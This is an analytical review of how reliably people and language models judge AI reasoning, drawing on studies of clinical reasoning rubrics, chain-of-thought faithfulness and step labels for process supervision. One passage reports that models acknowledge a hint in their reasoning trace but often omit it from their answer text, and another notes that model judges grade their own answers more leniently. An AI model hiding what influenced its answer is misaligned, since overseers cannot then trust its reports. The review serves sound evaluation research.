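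The test also shows only whether the text influences the answer, not whether it accurately describes the computation inside the model. A person who knows that 6 × 7 is 42 can write out a correct derivation and ignore a misprint in it. Similarly, a trace that does not influence the answer may still be a fair account of how to solve the problem. A rater cannot tell from the wording of a faulty step alone whether it ruined the answer or had no effect on it.

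### Readers misjudge which steps matter

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell, by reading a model's reasoning, which earlier step a given step depended on. They collected reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 on 15 school mathematics problems. For each sentence they studied, they removed earlier sentences one at a time and had the model write that sentence again. They turned off random variation, so any change had to come from the removal. If the new sentence had a clearly different meaning, the original had depended on the removed sentence.

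Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree then answered 50 questions. Each question showed the trace up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences. Participants had to pick the only one of the four that had changed the target when the researchers removed it. They also saw how the changed target would begin. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. A background in science, familiarity with AI reasoning and extra time on a question made no significant difference.

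When participants agreed on an answer, they were often wrong. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option, but that option was right only about 40% of the time. Accuracy also depended heavily on the model, at 38% for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen-3.

One question suggests why people did so badly. A man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct option was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Removing that sentence led the model to write about something else next. An earlier sentence that restates the length of the sprints is an obvious choice, but removing it probably made no difference because the problem still gave the length.

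The experiment therefore measured whether people can predict what influences the next sentence. People may be much better at judging whether a step follows logically from what came before, which is a different task. The participants were also not experts in anything the problems required beyond simple arithmetic. Still, the result is a strong reason to doubt claims such as "the model reached this diagnosis because of the fever" when the only evidence is that the trace mentions the fever before the diagnosis.

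### Comparing a doctor's note with a model's trace

A doctor's note or a model's trace can omit something that influenced the conclusion, as the shoppers omitted position and the models omitted hints. It can also contain a sound argument that had little to do with reaching the conclusion. A rater can judge from the text whether the argument supports the conclusion, but not whether the conclusion would have been different without it.

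A doctor usually writes the note after deciding, while a model writes its trace before the answer. In this respect the trace is more like thinking aloud, and an explanation the model gives after its answer is more like the note. Thinking aloud apparently has little effect on people's accuracy, but models give more accurate answers when they write out their reasoning first. The trace can therefore be part of the process that produces the answer, and on hard problems it may be better evidence of that process than a note written afterwards.

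The other main difference is that researchers can rerun a model. They can ask it the same question twice, changing only the hint or one step, and turn off random variation so that any difference in the answer comes from the change. A person remembers the first attempt, so psychologists usually have to compare groups. Nisbett and Wilson's results imply that about half the students who gave an expected answer after learning the word pairs would have given it anyway, but nobody could tell which ones. An examiner testing doctors can likewise change a finding in a written case and compare two groups, but can't remove one thought from a doctor's mind and let the diagnosis continue from there.

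These interventions require the original trace and a way to make the model continue from an edited version. Levy and colleagues chose publicly available models, and note that they could not examine the reasoning of Claude or ChatGPT directly. Some developers release only a summary of the trace. A rater who grades a summary may blame the model for a gap that the summary introduced, or miss a fault that it left out.

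In Young's study, a keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the texts that accompanied the answers. A rater who saw only the answer texts would have missed most of the evidence that a hint had played a part. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, though answer texts may also leave it out because they are shorter. Keyword searches are crude, however, and an answer text is not the same as a developer's summary.

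## How well do experts grade the clinical reasoning that models write?

Two physicians who graded a model's written reasoning with the R-IDEA rubric agreed almost perfectly, but they gave nearly every response full marks. In studies where the quality of the reasoning varied more, experts usually agreed moderately well, though they read no more than 100 samples. Researchers who want larger samples now use language models as graders.

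### Full marks on a rubric for trainees

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview in several experiments, one of which used R-IDEA. *Science* published a revised version in April 2026, without "superhuman" in the title.

The R-IDEA experiment used 20 virtual patient cases from NEJM Healer, a teaching programme for clinical reasoning. Each case has four stages, from the first presentation to the test results. At every stage, the model wrote a summary of the problem, a ranked list of possible diagnoses and a justification, for a total of 80 responses. Two attending physicians scored them, and a third settled disagreements. The comparison scores for physicians and GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, came from an earlier study of the same cases.

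| Who wrote the responses | Perfect R-IDEA scores out of 80 |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 78 |
| GPT-4 | 47 |
| Attending physicians | 28 |
| Residents | 16 |

The two raters gave the same score to 79 of o1-preview's 80 responses, with a kappa of 0.89. The raw agreement is weak evidence of reliable judgment, because 78 responses had a final score of ten, and a rater who gave every response ten points would have matched all of those. Kappa corrects for this, but its value here depends on a few imperfect responses.

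Changing a single verdict can shift such a kappa substantially. In a simplified example, two raters mark each of 80 responses as perfect or imperfect. If both mark the same two responses as imperfect and one rater also marks a third, they agree on 79 and kappa is 0.79. If that rater then changes one of the two shared verdicts to perfect, they agree on 78 and kappa drops to 0.49.

The same imbalance lowered kappa in another experiment, in which two physicians scored the model's choice of diagnostic tests. They agreed on 86% of cases, but kappa was only 0.28 because nearly all the choices were good. On three other tasks that pairs of physicians graded, kappa ranged from 0.42 to 0.71, which is probably a better guide to how well physicians agree about a model's work.

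R-IDEA can still detect a missing part when most scores are near the maximum. It distinguished residents, attending physicians and GPT-4 because the doctors' responses more often lacked something that earns a point. But it cannot rank two complete responses, even if one cites the decisive finding and the other cites two minor ones. Its designers wanted to find gaps in trainees' notes, such as missing explanations of alternative diagnoses. o1-preview was prompted to include most of the parts the rubric rewards, so a high score partly reflects following instructions. The physician graders also scored the response it wrote for its reader, not its chain of thought.

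Another measure from the same cases suggests that the gap in R-IDEA scores exaggerates the clinical difference. Brodeur and colleagues measured the share of diagnoses a doctor must not miss that each response to the first presentation included. The median for o1-preview was 92%, which was not significantly higher than for GPT-4, attending physicians or residents. Only 18 cases had such diagnoses, so a modest advantage could have gone undetected.

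### Rubrics that reward long lists

In the most widely quoted result from the *Science* version, o1-preview scored 89% on five management cases, while physicians using conventional resources scored 34%. (The model's score was 86% in the preprint.) Allen Li argued in an online letter to the journal, which he reprinted in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, that this gap is partly due to a rubric that rewards long lists.

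One question in that rubric is about how to investigate involuntary weight loss. It offers 19 points across 22 items and deducts nothing for unnecessary or wrong tests, whereas even the old patient management problems deducted points for unnecessary ones. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, as does screening for food insecurity. A model that lists everything will collect most of the points and outscore a physician who names only the few most useful tests. Li notes an exception, a question on antibiotics that gives no points for clinically wrong choices.

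Li's other example is a test plan that o1-preview proposed for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease. It included four specialist consultations and more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy. The plan scored 1 out of 2, meaning "helpful", because the scale had no penalty for excess.

The objection applies less to R-IDEA, which limits the credit for each part. But R-IDEA doesn't penalise length either, so writing a lot is still a safe way to earn full credit on every part.

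Long lists probably explain only part of the gap on the management cases. GPT-4's median score on the same questions and rubric was 42%, close to the 41% for physicians who could use it. If any model could score well just by writing more than a physician, GPT-4 should have done much better, unless its answers were far shorter than o1-preview's. Researchers could test how much list length matters by rescoring the answers with a limit on the number of actions, as key-feature examinations do.

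Li also argues that the model's advantage was small or absent wherever the task called for focused judgement. One of his examples is a set of six diagnostic cases on which o1-preview did not score significantly higher than physicians. The estimated difference was 20 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 0 to 41, which is too imprecise to show that the advantage was small.

His point about the comparison groups is stronger. In most of the experiments, the physicians' scores came from earlier publications, so differences between graders could explain some of the gap. Li also writes in his introduction that the physicians had different cases from the model, but Brodeur and colleagues reused the same cases for the R-IDEA and management comparisons.

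Li considers the emergency-room experiment the strongest. Two physicians rated lists of diagnoses for real patients without knowing whether a model or an attending physician had written them. In the *Science* version, OpenAI's o1 identified the diagnosis in 67% of cases at triage, compared with 55% and 50% for two attending physicians. By admission, the figures were 82% for o1 and 79% and 70% for the physicians. The raters judged only the diagnoses, not the reasoning behind them. A fair comparison of reasoning would need the same design, with the same raters reading the model's and the physicians' reasoning without knowing who wrote it.

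The researchers describe the emergency-room experiment as a proof of concept and note that the study covers only six aspects of clinical reasoning. Li also quotes their warning in *Science* that benchmarks built on tidy cases may overstate how models perform on real clinical data. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, defends the claim that the models' diagnostic performance holds up on real data, but adds that deploying them would not necessarily improve care. That interview does not address whether the rubrics give too much credit for lists.

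### High scores for reasoning from too little information

In July 2026, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues applied R-IDEA to chains of thought in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*. They wrote 20 difficult cases of blood disease, mostly cancer, and gave them to 32 models. Each case has three rounds: an outpatient visit, a hospital work-up, and a final round with genetic and molecular results. The models started each round with a short scenario and had to request further information one item at a time. They decided when to stop and commit to a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan.

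A model's overall accuracy was the average of its scores on those three parts, with half credit for partly correct answers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1%, and the average across models was 56.3%. Seventeen of the models supplied their full chains of thought. The researchers obtained 1,008 R-IDEA evaluations of these traces, each covering one model's work on one round of a case. The average score was 8.22 out of 10, and 91% of the evaluations reached the threshold of 6 for high-quality reasoning, compared with 53% of the doctors' notes in the original R-IDEA study.

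Agents running Claude Opus 4.6, not clinicians, produced these scores using an adapted version of the rubric. An author based in a radiology department checked a random 50 of the 1,008 evaluations, but the paper gives no figure for how often that author agreed with the agents. The paper's reported kappa of 0.80 measures agreement between a human expert and a separate judge, made up of five copies of GPT-5 Mini, in grading the final answers. The human expert was a haematologist who had also written the cases.

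Claude Opus 4.6 graded its own traces along with those of 16 other models. Claude models took three of the top four places on R-IDEA, which could reflect favouritism or better reasoning. Two other Claude models finished in the lower half, so the ranking alone is not enough to tell which.

The abstract describes the R-IDEA scores as "decorrelated" from accuracy, but the results section reports a positive correlation of 0.56 (p = 0.02) between each model's average R-IDEA score and its overall accuracy, across 17 models. Models with better-scoring traces tended to give better answers. The abstract's wording fits the separate observation that almost all the traces passed while the answers were often deficient. A correlation cannot show this, because it does not depend on how high the scores are overall.

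The correlation also depends heavily on the three least accurate of the 17 models. Calculated from the published averages, it falls from 0.56 to about 0.16 without them. Removing extreme cases usually weakens a correlation, and 14 models is a small sample. Still, the R-IDEA scores seem to have separated the weakest models from the rest without ranking the rest well.

Neither figure shows whether a given model's higher-scoring traces were more likely to end in a correct diagnosis. Anyone using trace scores to decide which of a model's answers to trust would need to know this.

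The models' main weakness was in gathering information, a part of clinical reasoning that R-IDEA doesn't cover. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, which contained the genetic results needed to choose a treatment. Across all 32 models, the share of information obtained correlated with accuracy at 0.69. For most models, R-IDEA scores rose slightly between the first and third rounds even though the share of information obtained fell, so a trace can score high when its reasoning is clear but based on too little information.

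The scores for alternative diagnoses show a similar gap. The traces earned 89% of the R-IDEA points for a differential diagnosis, which the original rubric awards for listing the candidates explicitly and in order. But the models averaged only 44% when the GPT-5 Mini judge compared their final lists with the experts'. Braitsch and colleagues caution that this is the most subjective part of their benchmark.

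The contrast between 91% and 68% nevertheless makes the traces look more misleading than they were. In the third round, only 12% of the diagnoses were completely wrong, while 47% were partly correct, often because the model named the right disease but not its exact subtype or risk group. Many of the high-scoring traces therefore probably led to incomplete answers rather than false ones.

### Agreement on answers and on reasoning

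Experts also disagree about models' answers, which gives a baseline for judging their agreement on reasoning. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked five models' answers to 200 questions as correct or incorrect. Each question was a flashcard sentence with one gap, and the physicians could see the reference answer. The average kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.61. They agreed far less about how difficult the questions were, with a coefficient of 0.21 on a scale similar to kappa's.

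These physicians graded without discussion or joint calibration, either of which might have raised their agreement. But their task was otherwise easier than grading a chain of thought, because the answers were short and had a key. Since the physicians disagreed about whether short answers were complete enough, experts are unlikely to agree more about a long argument without a key.

| Study | What the experts judged | Sample | Agreement between experts |
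|---|---|---|---|
| Philipp and colleagues | Whether a short answer was correct | 1,000 answers, 10 physicians | Kappa 0.61 |
| Brodeur and colleagues | R-IDEA score for written reasoning | 80 responses, 2 physicians | Kappa 0.89 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Four qualities of a mental-health trace | 100 traces, 2 raters | 83% to 92%, uncorrected for chance |
| Kuroki and colleagues | Two qualities of a chemistry trace | 60 traces, 2 chemists | Rank correlations of 0.65 and 0.73 |

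The figures in the last column are on different scales, so the table can't show whether experts agree more about answers or about reasoning.

The mental-health figures come from *MIRAMIND* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025). A counsellor with 14 years' experience and a second rater trained in psychological measurement independently scored the same 100 traces from 0 to 2. They agreed on 92% of the traces when scoring whether the clinical terms were necessary, 86% for whether the steps were informative, 85% for logical coherence, and 83% for whether the number of steps was right.

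We can roughly correct the two human raters' agreement for chance on three of these qualities, because the researchers published both percent agreement and kappa for a machine judge compared with the raters' agreed scores. If chance agreement between the two raters was the same as in that comparison, their kappas were about 0.8 for terminology, 0.7 for the number of steps and 0.5 for informativeness. The kappa for informativeness is much less impressive than the raters' 86% agreement.

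In the study's main results, Xiao and colleagues gave zero to any trace that ended in a wrong answer, however good its reasoning, so the scores are hard to interpret as judgements of a process. A separate analysis of only correct answers showed a similar pattern for the model they had trained.

The experiments on outcome bias suggest that physicians may also mix process and outcome even when no rule requires it. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected analyses of nine cases from six models and eight doctors, then had 11 other physicians help develop a set of rating scales. In that pilot, ratings for diagnostic accuracy and soundness of reasoning correlated at 0.76. Some correlation is expected, because better reasoning often produces better diagnoses. But one physician said in an interview that if the diagnosis is wrong, "even the clearest inquiry logic won't help".

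*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had two physicians compare pairs of reasoning traces. The diagnoses in each pair were either both right or both wrong, which controlled for the outcome. One trace came from an ordinary prompt, and the other summarised a discussion in which several copies of a model tested each diagnosis by working out how it would change if a finding were different. The physicians preferred the summary in 67% of their judgements and the ordinary trace in 17%.

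However, there were only 12 pairs, so those percentages correspond to 16 and 4 of 24 judgements. If the two physicians always agreed, the summary won eight of the 12 pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 35% to 90%. Both physicians also co-wrote the paper. You and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small to represent the range of clinical cases.

### Single traces and model averages

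A developer comparing models needs raters to agree about each model's average quality. Process supervision is more demanding because it depends on judgments of individual traces or even steps. Raters may agree much more at one of these levels than at the other.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) gave ten models a simulated chemical reaction and 20 possible mechanisms, and had each model choose experiments over five rounds to find the right mechanism. Two researchers with chemistry expertise then scored 60 traces, six per model, from 0 to 2 without knowing which model had written them. They judged whether the proposed experiment tested the difference the model had identified between mechanisms, and whether the model predicted specifically how the results would differ. The table gives the rank correlations between the two experts, with 95% confidence intervals.

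| Quality | Across 60 single traces | Across 10 model averages |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment design | 0.73 (0.51 to 0.90) | 0.60 (−0.26 to 0.91) |
| Prediction | 0.65 (0.45 to 0.81) | 0.94 (0.76 to 1.00) |

Averaging raised agreement about prediction, as it normally does. The two experts ranked the ten models almost identically, although they often disagreed about individual traces. A figure of 0.94 would therefore overstate the reliability of a label on a single trace.

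For experiment design, the correlation was lower for the averages. With only ten models, small errors can change the order of those with similar scores, and the confidence interval is so wide that the experts' true agreement could be close to zero or very high. These results do not show that the experts could rank the models on experiment design.

### Language models as judges

Kuroki and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 score 1,200 traces on four qualities, while their experts scored 60 traces on two. This raises the question of whether the models' additional scores are as good as the experts'.

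When grading short answers against a key, the best model judges agree with physicians almost as well as physicians agree with each other. Philipp and colleagues compared nine models' verdicts with the physicians' majority verdict. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.69, against 0.71 for a physician compared with the rest of the panel. Results are more mixed when models grade reasoning. In the mental-health study, the model judge's kappa with the human raters' agreed scores was between 0.43 and 0.48 on three of the four qualities. On the fourth, logical coherence, it matched the agreed scores on all 70 traces tested. This is surprising because the two human raters had disagreed about coherence on 15 of 100 traces.

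An answer key that covers the reasoning itself may help. Braitsch and colleagues cite MedThink-Bench, a benchmark that compares a model's medical reasoning with reasoning written by experts. Its automated scores correlated with expert judgement at 0.87. But experts would have to write out the reasoning for every case, which limits how many cases this method can cover.

In the chemistry study, the two AI judges agreed more with each other than with the experts. On experiment design, the judges' average scores for each model had a rank correlation of 0.98. Their combined scores had a correlation of 0.58 with one expert's averages and 0.82 with the other's. The two judges may overlook the same flaws, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

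The chemistry study also offers little evidence on whether judges recognise bad reasoning. Both judges gave the top score for experiment design to 21 of the 48 traces that neither had written, and the experts nearly always agreed. Both gave the bottom score to only three traces for prediction and to none for experiment design. A labeller's main job in process supervision is to find faulty steps, and a sample with so few clear failures cannot test whether experts can do this.

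Machine judges also have faults. Philipp and colleagues found that four of the five models that graded their own answers did so more generously than judges from other model families. Physicians declined to give a verdict more often as questions became harder, but seven of the nine models declined in about 0.5% of cases or fewer.

More machine scores reduce random error when comparing models. But as with machine-scored essays, checking a machine judge against human ratings cannot reveal a bias that the judge shares with the raters.

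Experts' scores can be checked against the models' actual performance. Kuroki and colleagues reran nine of their models with a prompt that spelled out the four steps the judges were scoring. Average scores for prediction rose for all nine. The rate at which the models identified the right mechanism changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. The judges gave the models credit for including what the prompt described, but there was no clear evidence that the models chose better experiments.

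## How consistently do people judge the steps of mathematical reasoning?

Reasoning should be easiest to judge in mathematics, because a step either follows from the earlier ones or does not. People tend to agree about clear mistakes, but they agree less about how much a proof may leave to the reader and how to treat a step that is correct but useless. Both disagreements affect the step labels that developers use for process supervision. Software can now check a fully formal proof without any labels, but people still have to check that the theorem it proves is the intended one.

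### Mathematicians judging proofs

Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. They disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Mathematicians who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

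The researchers then showed mathematicians who had accepted the argument a reason that others had given for rejecting it. Most did not change their verdict. If they had overlooked a flaw, they should have changed their minds when they saw it. This suggests that they already knew about the gap, or could see it once the researchers pointed it out, and still thought the proof was good enough.

Inglis and Alcock recorded some of the reasons for such disagreements in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*. Twelve mathematicians at a British university each judged six short proofs. They reliably rejected the three with clear mistakes but disagreed about the other three, splitting six to six on one of them. Two of the mathematicians questioned this proof without finding a false statement in it. One objected that it was unclear how the exponential function and the logarithm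 were defined, since each can be defined from the other, but added, "I bet it works". The other thought the proof was probably valid but worried about how much calculus lay behind the phrase "By the properties of e".

Disagreements like these arise because nobody writes out every inference in an ordinary proof. At each gap, readers have to decide whether the step needs a justification, work out which one the author had in mind, and judge whether it is sound. Competent readers can disagree at any of these points, and they may also fill the gap differently. In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008), eight mathematicians thought aloud while checking proofs in number theory. They sometimes constructed a rigorous argument for a doubtful step, and sometimes tried a few examples and moved on.

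Mathematicians' own descriptions of how they check proofs may not be accurate either. Some of Weber's participants said that they first skim a proof for its structure and then return to the details. Inglis and Alcock tracked their participants' eye movements and found no sign of this. On average, the mathematicians first looked at the last line when half their reading time had passed. However, they were not the mathematicians Weber interviewed, and the proofs they read were short, so mathematicians may still skim longer ones.

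The 2013 result probably exaggerates how often mathematicians disagree, because it comes from a single contentious argument. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, gave 94 mathematicians five arguments. There was a strong consensus that the proofs using standard methods were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and one that relied on a computer, but regarded both as unusual and knew that colleagues might judge them differently.

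However, mathematicians do not always agree even on simple proofs. Four of the arguments in Weber's 2008 study were students' attempts to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. According to Inglis and Alcock, all eight mathematicians agreed about two of them, one dissented on the third, and two dissented on the fourth. By those counts, two mathematicians picked at random would have agreed on about 83% of the verdicts.

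Mathematicians' judgments of a proof also depend on who they think wrote it. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) gave nine mathematicians three proofs that left out small details, such as a statement that n must be even. Most accepted the proofs when told that a colleague had presented them in a lecture, but they were more critical when told that a student had written them. One admitted to reading a colleague's proof on the assumption that it would be correct.

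The mathematicians always saw the colleague's version first, so some of the extra criticism could have come from reading the proof a second time. They also had a good reason to treat the two authors differently, because a colleague who omits an easy step can almost certainly supply it, while a student may have left it out because of a misunderstanding. Similarly, labellers who assume that a language model could fill a gap in its solution will accept steps that a more suspicious labeller would reject.

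### How labellers mark steps

The best-known collection of step labels is PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions that a model based on GPT-4 had written for competition-style problems. That model is long out of date, but later projects borrowed from the labelling scheme.

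Labellers gave each step one of three labels. The researchers' summary of the instructions defines them as follows:

- Neutral: the step is appropriate in context, reasonable and correct, and any computation in it is easy to verify.
- Positive: the step meets all these conditions and also makes progress towards the solution.
- Negative: any other step.

A negative label therefore does not always mean a step is false. A labeller who followed these definitions strictly would also mark a step negative if it gave the right result of a long calculation without showing the working.

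Elsewhere in the paper, Lightman and colleagues describe the neutral label differently, as a way to record ambiguity. Their examples are a subtly misleading step and a poor suggestion that is technically valid. Under the definitions above, a labeller could easily judge a misleading step unreasonable and mark it negative. The researchers postponed part of this problem by deciding later whether to count neutral steps as good or bad, but that does not help when labellers disagree about whether a step is neutral or negative.

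To screen the labellers, the researchers prepared 30 questions and marked which steps a labeller could reasonably call incorrect. Only people who matched these labels at least 75% of the time could join the main phase. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 further test problems into each round of work. They removed labellers whose work had declined too much and used common mistakes to prepare training material.

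This procedure measures how often labellers agree with the researchers, and the paper's account of the labelling gives no figure for how often they agree with each other. The entry standard alone would allow a lot of disagreement. Suppose two labellers each match the gold label on 75% of questions, each question has two possible answers, and their mistakes are independent. Both would be right on 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% of questions and both wrong on 0.25 × 0.25 = 6%, so they would agree on only about 62%. Most labellers presumably did better than the minimum.

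In an early phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, labellers judged several possible next steps at each point and could write their own if all of them were bad. The solutions often contained long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made no progress. In the main phase, labellers read complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. This saved time, and labellers didn't have to decide whether a sound inference from an earlier mistake deserves credit. But one disputed label could determine whether the later steps were labelled.

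### Two labellers and one solution

A word problem from *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) shows how this can happen. Concert tickets cost $40 each. Mr Doe buys 10. Mr Benson buys 12 and gets a 5% discount on each ticket beyond the tenth. How much does Mr Benson pay? The discount is $2 on each of two tickets, so he pays $480 − $4 = $476.

The paper gives a faulty six-step solution that still reaches this answer. The table paraphrases the solution and adds labels that two hypothetical labellers might give under the PRM800K definitions, stopping at the first negative step.

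| Step | Labeller A | Labeller B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mr Doe paid 10 × $40 = $400 | Neutral | Negative |
| 2. Without a discount, Mr Benson would pay 12 × $40 = $480 | Positive | No label |
| 3. His discount was 2 × ($40 − $38) = $4, or $2 per ticket | Positive | No label |
| 4. So his discount was $0.02 per ticket | Negative | No label |
| 5. With the discount, he paid $480 − 2 × $2 = $478 | No label | No label |
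| 6. Therefore, he paid $476 | No label | No label |

Both labellers can do the arithmetic, and both know that Mr Doe's bill is irrelevant to the question. Labeller A passes step 1 because it is true, easy to check and harmless. Labeller B rejects it because a calculation about the wrong customer is not appropriate in context. They agree that the solution contains a bad step but disagree about which bad step comes first, and they give different labels to step 1, the only step they both label.

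Neither of them reaches step 5, where the subtraction is wrong, or step 6, which gives the right answer but does not follow from step 5. A stricter labeller might have stopped at step 3, because the solution never shows where the $38 comes from.

Labeller B's verdict also gives a true statement the same label as a false one, since the label does not record the reason. Other projects use slightly different criteria. In *PSPO*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) had people label steps in numerical reasoning problems. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model label solutions in 14 subjects, including mathematics, law and health. Annotators in the 2024 verification study answered separate questions about relevance, arithmetic, logical consistency and overall correctness.

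| Project | Correct step that does not help | Irrelevant step | What the labeller knew about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightman and colleagues | Neutral | Negative if inappropriate in context | The correct final answer, but no worked solution |
| Li and colleagues | Neutral | Negative | The correct answer |
| Zeng and colleagues | Probably "OK", the middle label | "BAD" | The correct answer (the labeller was a model) |
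| *General Purpose Verification* | Answered under relevance | Answered under relevance | The instructions mention no answer |

An unhelpful step differs only slightly from an irrelevant one, but the difference decides whether a step counts as acceptable or bad, and this can affect many labels. Based on the published counts, about 10% of the labels in Li and colleagues' data were neutral, ranging from 3% to 14% across their six sets of problems.

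It can also be hard to tell whether a step helps. The 2024 study included puzzles in which several people either turn a coin over or leave it alone, and the solver must work out which side ends up on top. A step noting that somebody did not turn the coin over doesn't change which side is up, but a careful solver needs it to keep track. The study's automatic relevance checker gave such steps lower scores on average, even though they were relevant.

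Asking separate questions avoids some of these problems. With the ticket problem, both labellers could have agreed that step 1 is arithmetically correct but irrelevant. However, they would have to answer four questions about every step.

Lightman and colleagues withheld worked solutions so that labellers would not favour one route to the answer. They did show labellers the final answer, which can help them notice their own misunderstandings. Knowing the answer exposes labellers to outcome bias, although in mathematics a wrong answer is fair evidence of a faulty step. In the main phase of PRM800K, only 13% of the solutions reached the correct answer, because the researchers chose wrong solutions that their reward model at the time rated highly.

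### Measured agreement on steps

The 2024 study is one of the few to measure how well people agree about individual steps. Eight annotators judged model-written solutions to school mathematics problems, common-sense questions and the coin puzzles. Their agreement varied widely on all four questions, even the one about arithmetic, where the instructions told them to consider only whether the calculations were right, not how the solution used them. The researchers had already clarified the guidelines because of similar variation in a pilot.

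The researchers suggest that the annotators had different reasoning styles. That could explain why they disagreed about relevance, but it is a weak explanation for disagreement about arithmetic, where 480 − 4 has one answer. The annotators more likely had lapses of attention, or different ideas about how to judge a step that contains no calculation. If wrong calculations were rare, a few such lapses could also have considerably lowered a chance-corrected measure of agreement.

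Percent agreement generally overstates how consistently people label steps, because most steps are correct and labellers would often agree by chance. In PRM800K, 73% of the labelled steps were correct. If two labellers each marked 73% of steps as correct and agreed on 85% of steps, their kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, would be only about 0.62.

ProcessBench, a test set that Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2024, includes only solutions on which at least three experts agreed. It contains 3,400 solutions, mostly to competition and olympiad problems, and experts marked the earliest wrong step in each or declared every step correct. Three experts first judged each solution, and the team added up to two more if they disagreed. Discarding solutions without enough agreement makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it also removes many of the solutions that are hardest to judge.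 A high score on ProcessBench is therefore not evidence that a model can judge the steps on which experts differ.

Most other published figures compare people's judgements with a machine's. Zeng and colleagues checked their model's labels by hand on 30 questions. For each question, they took one solution the model had labelled correct and two it had labelled wrong.

| Source of the labels | What people checked | Agreement |
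|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 30 solutions labelled correct | 83% |
| Zeng and colleagues | 60 solutions labelled wrong | 70% |
| *PRO-Step* | Steps in 50 attempts to answer questions by searching | 84% |
| *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation* | 450 steps in software testing | 90% |

The samples in the first two rows are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 66% to 93% for solutions labelled correct and about 57% to 80% for those labelled wrong. From the two results, Zeng and colleagues estimate that about 75% of their solutions have correct labels. They compare this with an estimate of around 80% for PRM800K, whose labels came from people.

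When the researchers removed the definitions of the labels and the correct answer from the model's instructions, agreement fell from 83% to 7% on the solutions the model had originally labelled correct and from 70% to 62% on the others. They removed both at once, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

The software-testing figure comes from *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026). The researchers labelled steps automatically by estimating how likely a solution was to succeed from each point, then inspected 450 labels and corrected 46. Because they started from existing labels, they may have accepted some they would not have chosen themselves.

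Agreement of 90% on steps is also not clearly better than 75% on whole solutions. Each of the 150 examples had three labels. If each label had a 90% chance of being right and errors were independent, all three would be right in about 73% of examples (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90). Under the same assumptions, a labeller would get every step right in only about 35% of ten-step solutions.

*PRO-Step* (2026) hints that reasoning steps are the hardest to judge. The researchers also had a more advanced model audit the original model's labels. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for steps that ran a search, and only 0.12 for reasoning steps. The researchers attribute the low figure to how subjective it is to decide whether a piece of reasoning adds useful new information. Reasoning steps made up only 10% of the audit, and these kappas compare two models instead of two people. Still, the same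 difficulty divided the two labellers over Mr Doe's tickets.

### Experts grading whole proofs

Experts seem to agree more when they grade a complete proof as right or wrong. The Open Proof Corpus, released in 2025, contains human verdicts on more than 5,000 proofs by language models. When two judges graded the same proof, they agreed about 90% of the time. If half the proofs were correct, that would correspond to a kappa of about 0.80, well above most of the figures for clinical reasoning.

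Judges agree more easily on a verdict for a whole proof than on labels for each step, because they only need to agree on whether the proof contains a serious error. The two labellers of the ticket problem would have agreed on that. Judges with a background in mathematical competitions also largely agree on how much detail a solution needs, unlike the mathematicians in the 2013 study.

However, as with the Dutch record review, the figure does not show whether the judges found the same fault, which is what matters for process supervision.

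Some high-profile results rest on a consensus, which hides how much the graders differed at first. When OpenAI tested a model on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, three former medallists graded each proof independently, and OpenAI reported the scores all three agreed on. This is a reasonable way to reach a sound verdict on six problems, but the scores before discussion would be more useful evidence of how reliable one grader is.

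### What a proof checker settles

A proof checker such as Lean makes human verdicts on individual steps unnecessary. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and proof in a formal language, and a small program called a kernel tests whether each inference follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. The kernel accepts no gaps, so people cannot disagree about how much the proof may leave out.

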